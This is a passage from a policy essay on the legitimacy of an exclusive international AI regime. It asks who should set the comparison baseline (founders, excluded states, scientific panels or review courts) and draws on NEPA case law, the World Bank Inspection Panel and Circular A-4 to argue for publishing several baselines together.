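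Excluded states could send their own expert to examine the evidence that must stay secret. British courts do something similar in some national security cases. A security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, sees the secret evidence and challenges it on behalf of a person who may not see it. The advocate generally can't discuss the evidence with that person afterwards, which makes it hard to know what to dispute. In 2009 the House of Lords ruled that terrorism suspects under control orders, which restricted their movements, must be told enough about the allegations to instruct their advocates effectively.

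An expert nominated by Brazil could likewise read the classified evaluations and report whether they support the members' conclusions. Washington would be less likely to admit an expert nominated by China. Even so, some outside check is valuable, because insiders can be badly wrong. In February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell cited intelligence when he told the UN Security Council that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons. UN inspectors in Iraq had found no stockpiles, and American investigators found none after the invasion. A claim that a rival is secretly racing to build superintelligence would rest on similar evidence.

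### Four candidates

| Who might decide | What they know | What they stand to gain | Why others might accept their decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding states | The most about frontier models and chips, apart from the companies | A baseline that makes exclusion look good | They would have to run the regime, but excluded states never gave them authority |
| Excluded states | The most about their own losses and plans | A baseline that makes their losses look large | They would have to live under the rules |
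| Independent scientific body | Published research, and whatever insiders share | Less, though its members have employers and nationalities | Expertise in effects, but not in which comparison is fair |
| Court or review panel | What the parties submit or it can compel | Little, if its members have secure positions | States agreed to its powers, if they did |

The race baseline depends partly on what China would do if there were no regime excluding it. Chinese officials know more about that than American intelligence does, but they would have a reason to play down any plan to race, just as American officials would have a reason to exaggerate it. An estimate by either government alone would therefore be hard to trust.

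Excluded states have the strongest claim to add alternatives to the list, because they know which arrangements they would join. Stauffacher wants donors to pay for officials and researchers from developing countries to take part in the UN's AI discussions. Without this funding, poor countries might be unable to use their right to propose alternatives.

A review panel could check how the others had done their work. The World Bank's Inspection Panel, created in 1993, hears complaints from people who say a Bank project has harmed them, and examines whether the Bank followed its own policies. For many years, those policies required the environmental assessment of a major project to compare it with feasible alternatives, including not doing the project. The Inspection Panel could therefore object to a missing comparison without deciding which option was best. An AI panel with similar powers could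 protect the list, but only if the founders had first agreed to a rule requiring such a list.

### What the scientific panels may assess

Two international scientific bodies already assess AI. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets the rules for one of them, the UN panel. The panel is to analyse existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It may not cover military AI, which is a serious limit for setting a baseline because much of the danger in an AI race is military.

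No more than two of the panel's 40 members may share a nationality or an affiliation. Two are American and two are Chinese, so the two countries with about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI clusters hold 10% of the seats. This makes it harder to dismiss the panel as a tool of the leading powers, but it leaves fewer members with inside knowledge of those powers' AI projects. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, members must disclose conflicts of interest, and the UN does not review or approve their findings. But members still depend on governments, because the General Assembly appoints them and may decide in its 2027 review whether the panel continues.

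Tony Oweke negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he says that governments need assessments that take account of political realities, but scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible.

The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Independent experts write it, with advice from a panel nominated by about 30 governments and several international organisations. They summarise the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how developers might manage those risks, but they do not recommend policies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the project and co-chairs the UN panel, which cites the *Safety Report* in several places. Agreement between the report and the UN panel is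 therefore weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups.

Neither body appears to have compared an exclusive regime with a race, an inclusive regime or a halt. The UN panel has compared open and closed models and considered where governments and developers might hold regular talks. It counted more than 40 types of governance instrument but found little evidence of how well they work. It plans a brief on that question, which could help estimate what a regime would achieve.

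The ban on prescribing policy would still allow a comparison of regimes. Climate scientists routinely report how much the world would warm under several emissions scenarios without telling governments which to choose. But experts can easily slip from comparing options to recommending one. According to TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI, il panel ONU chiede regole subito ai governi*, the UN panel's first thematic report, on AI agents, urges governments to adopt safeguards before the science is settled. That may be good advice, but it depends on a judgement about how much to give up for the sake of caution. If the same experts said which baseline should decide a regime's legitimacy, they would be making a moral choice that their expertise doesn't qualify them to make for everyone else.

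Neither body can compel a company or a government to hand over evidence. In November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for an international framework on AI risk, with independent oversight, to be in place by 2027 (WAM, *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards*, 2026).

### How a narrow purpose removes the alternatives

American environmental law shows what can happen when the body proposing a project also lists the alternatives to it. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, in force since 1970, a federal agency must prepare an impact statement before it undertakes or approves a major project that would significantly affect the environment. The agency has to compare the project with reasonable alternatives, including not going ahead, but it doesn't have to choose the least harmful one.

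An alternative is reasonable only if it serves the project's purpose, so whoever defines the purpose can control which alternatives are considered. The city of Marion, Illinois, needed a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers to dam a creek and create a reservoir for itself and a neighbouring water district. The Corps accepted the city's description of the purpose, which was to supply both places from a single source. This ruled out supplying them from separate sources before anyone had studied whether that would work better.

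Opponents of the dam sued. In *Simmons v. Army Corps of Engineers* (1997), a federal appeals court ruled that the Corps should have examined whether a single source was necessary. It warned that an agency could "contrive a purpose so slender as to define competing 'reasonable alternatives' out of consideration".

The founders of an AI regime could do the same. If they say its purpose is to keep frontier AI in the hands of the United States and its allies, only an exclusive regime can achieve that purpose. If the purpose is to reduce the risk of catastrophe, an inclusive regime and a halt must also be considered.

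Courts have sometimes been less strict. In a 1991 case about expanding the airport in Toledo, Ohio, for a cargo company, the aviation regulator had studied only two options in depth, approving the expansion and not approving it. Opponents wanted it to consider other sites, but an appeals court in Washington accepted the two options. A defender who compares the exclusive regime only with having no regime is making the same kind of two-option comparison.

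The law has since moved further in the agencies' favour. In 2023 Congress amended the Act to require that alternatives be feasible and meet the proposal's purpose and need. In 2025 the White House's Council on Environmental Quality withdrew the regulations that had bound all federal agencies since the late 1970s, so agencies now rely more on their own procedures. In May of that year, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about a railway in Utah, the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies on how broad and detailed an impact statement needs to be. It also said that a flaw in the statement does not automatically cancel the project's approval. The dispute was over the railway's indirect effects, so the Court did not overrule *Simmons*, but a judge who follows its instructions is less likely to reject an agency's account of its own purpose.

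One reason to defer to an American agency is that it answers to an elected government, which voters can replace. The states excluded from an AI regime could not replace its founders, so a panel reviewing the founders' list would have less reason to defer to them. But the founders would probably write the panel's rules, and they might prefer a deferential panel.

### Publishing several baselines together

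Another remedy is to stop the founders from presenting only one comparison. Circular A-4, the White House's 2003 guidance on cost-benefit analysis, tells regulators to consider using several baselines if more than one is reasonable and the choice would significantly change the result. A similar rule for an AI regime could require its members to publish comparisons of the regime with a race, an inclusive regime, a halt and at least one baseline proposed by the excluded states. The members would also give separate figures for each group of states, list their assumptions, and say what they had withheld and why.

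This would show where the choice of baseline matters. In the invented example, changing the baseline reverses the verdict on the total, but the capable excluded states lose whether the baseline is the race, the inclusive regime or the halt. They can therefore complain without first settling which baseline is right, although the choice affects how much compensation they could claim.

The main objection is that publishing several baselines only postpones the judgment. Members would quote the comparison with a race, excluded states would quote the comparison with an inclusive regime, and a minister deciding whether to obey the chip rules would be no better off. Publishing them together might also suggest that a far-fetched alternative deserves as much weight as a likely one.

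The work could also take years. American agencies took about four and a half years on average to complete the impact statements they finished between 2010 and 2018. If each year of waiting carried a 2% risk of catastrophe, a delay of that length would cut the exclusive regime's expected total from 190 to about 173.5, and its advantage over the race from 22 to about 5.5.

The members could avoid most of the delay by starting the regime provisionally. They would first show that it does better than a race, and then have a fixed period, perhaps two years, to publish the other comparisons. The ban on frontier development by other states would lapse if the members missed the deadline or if a feasible alternative turned out to be significantly better. The members would thus use both of Buchanan and Keohane's comparisons, the one with a race to decide whether the regime may begin and the one with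 alternative institutions to decide whether the exclusion may continue. The later comparisons would have to use conditions at the founding, since two years of exclusion could already have weakened the excluded states.

The objection is partly right, because somebody would still have to decide what counts as "feasible" and "significantly better". Governments could agree on definitions before they see the estimates, which would make it harder to pick the ones that suit them. But they can already guess how they would fare under most baselines. Chinese officials can tell without a published estimate that a rule based on equal participation would favour China more than one based on the current chip controls.
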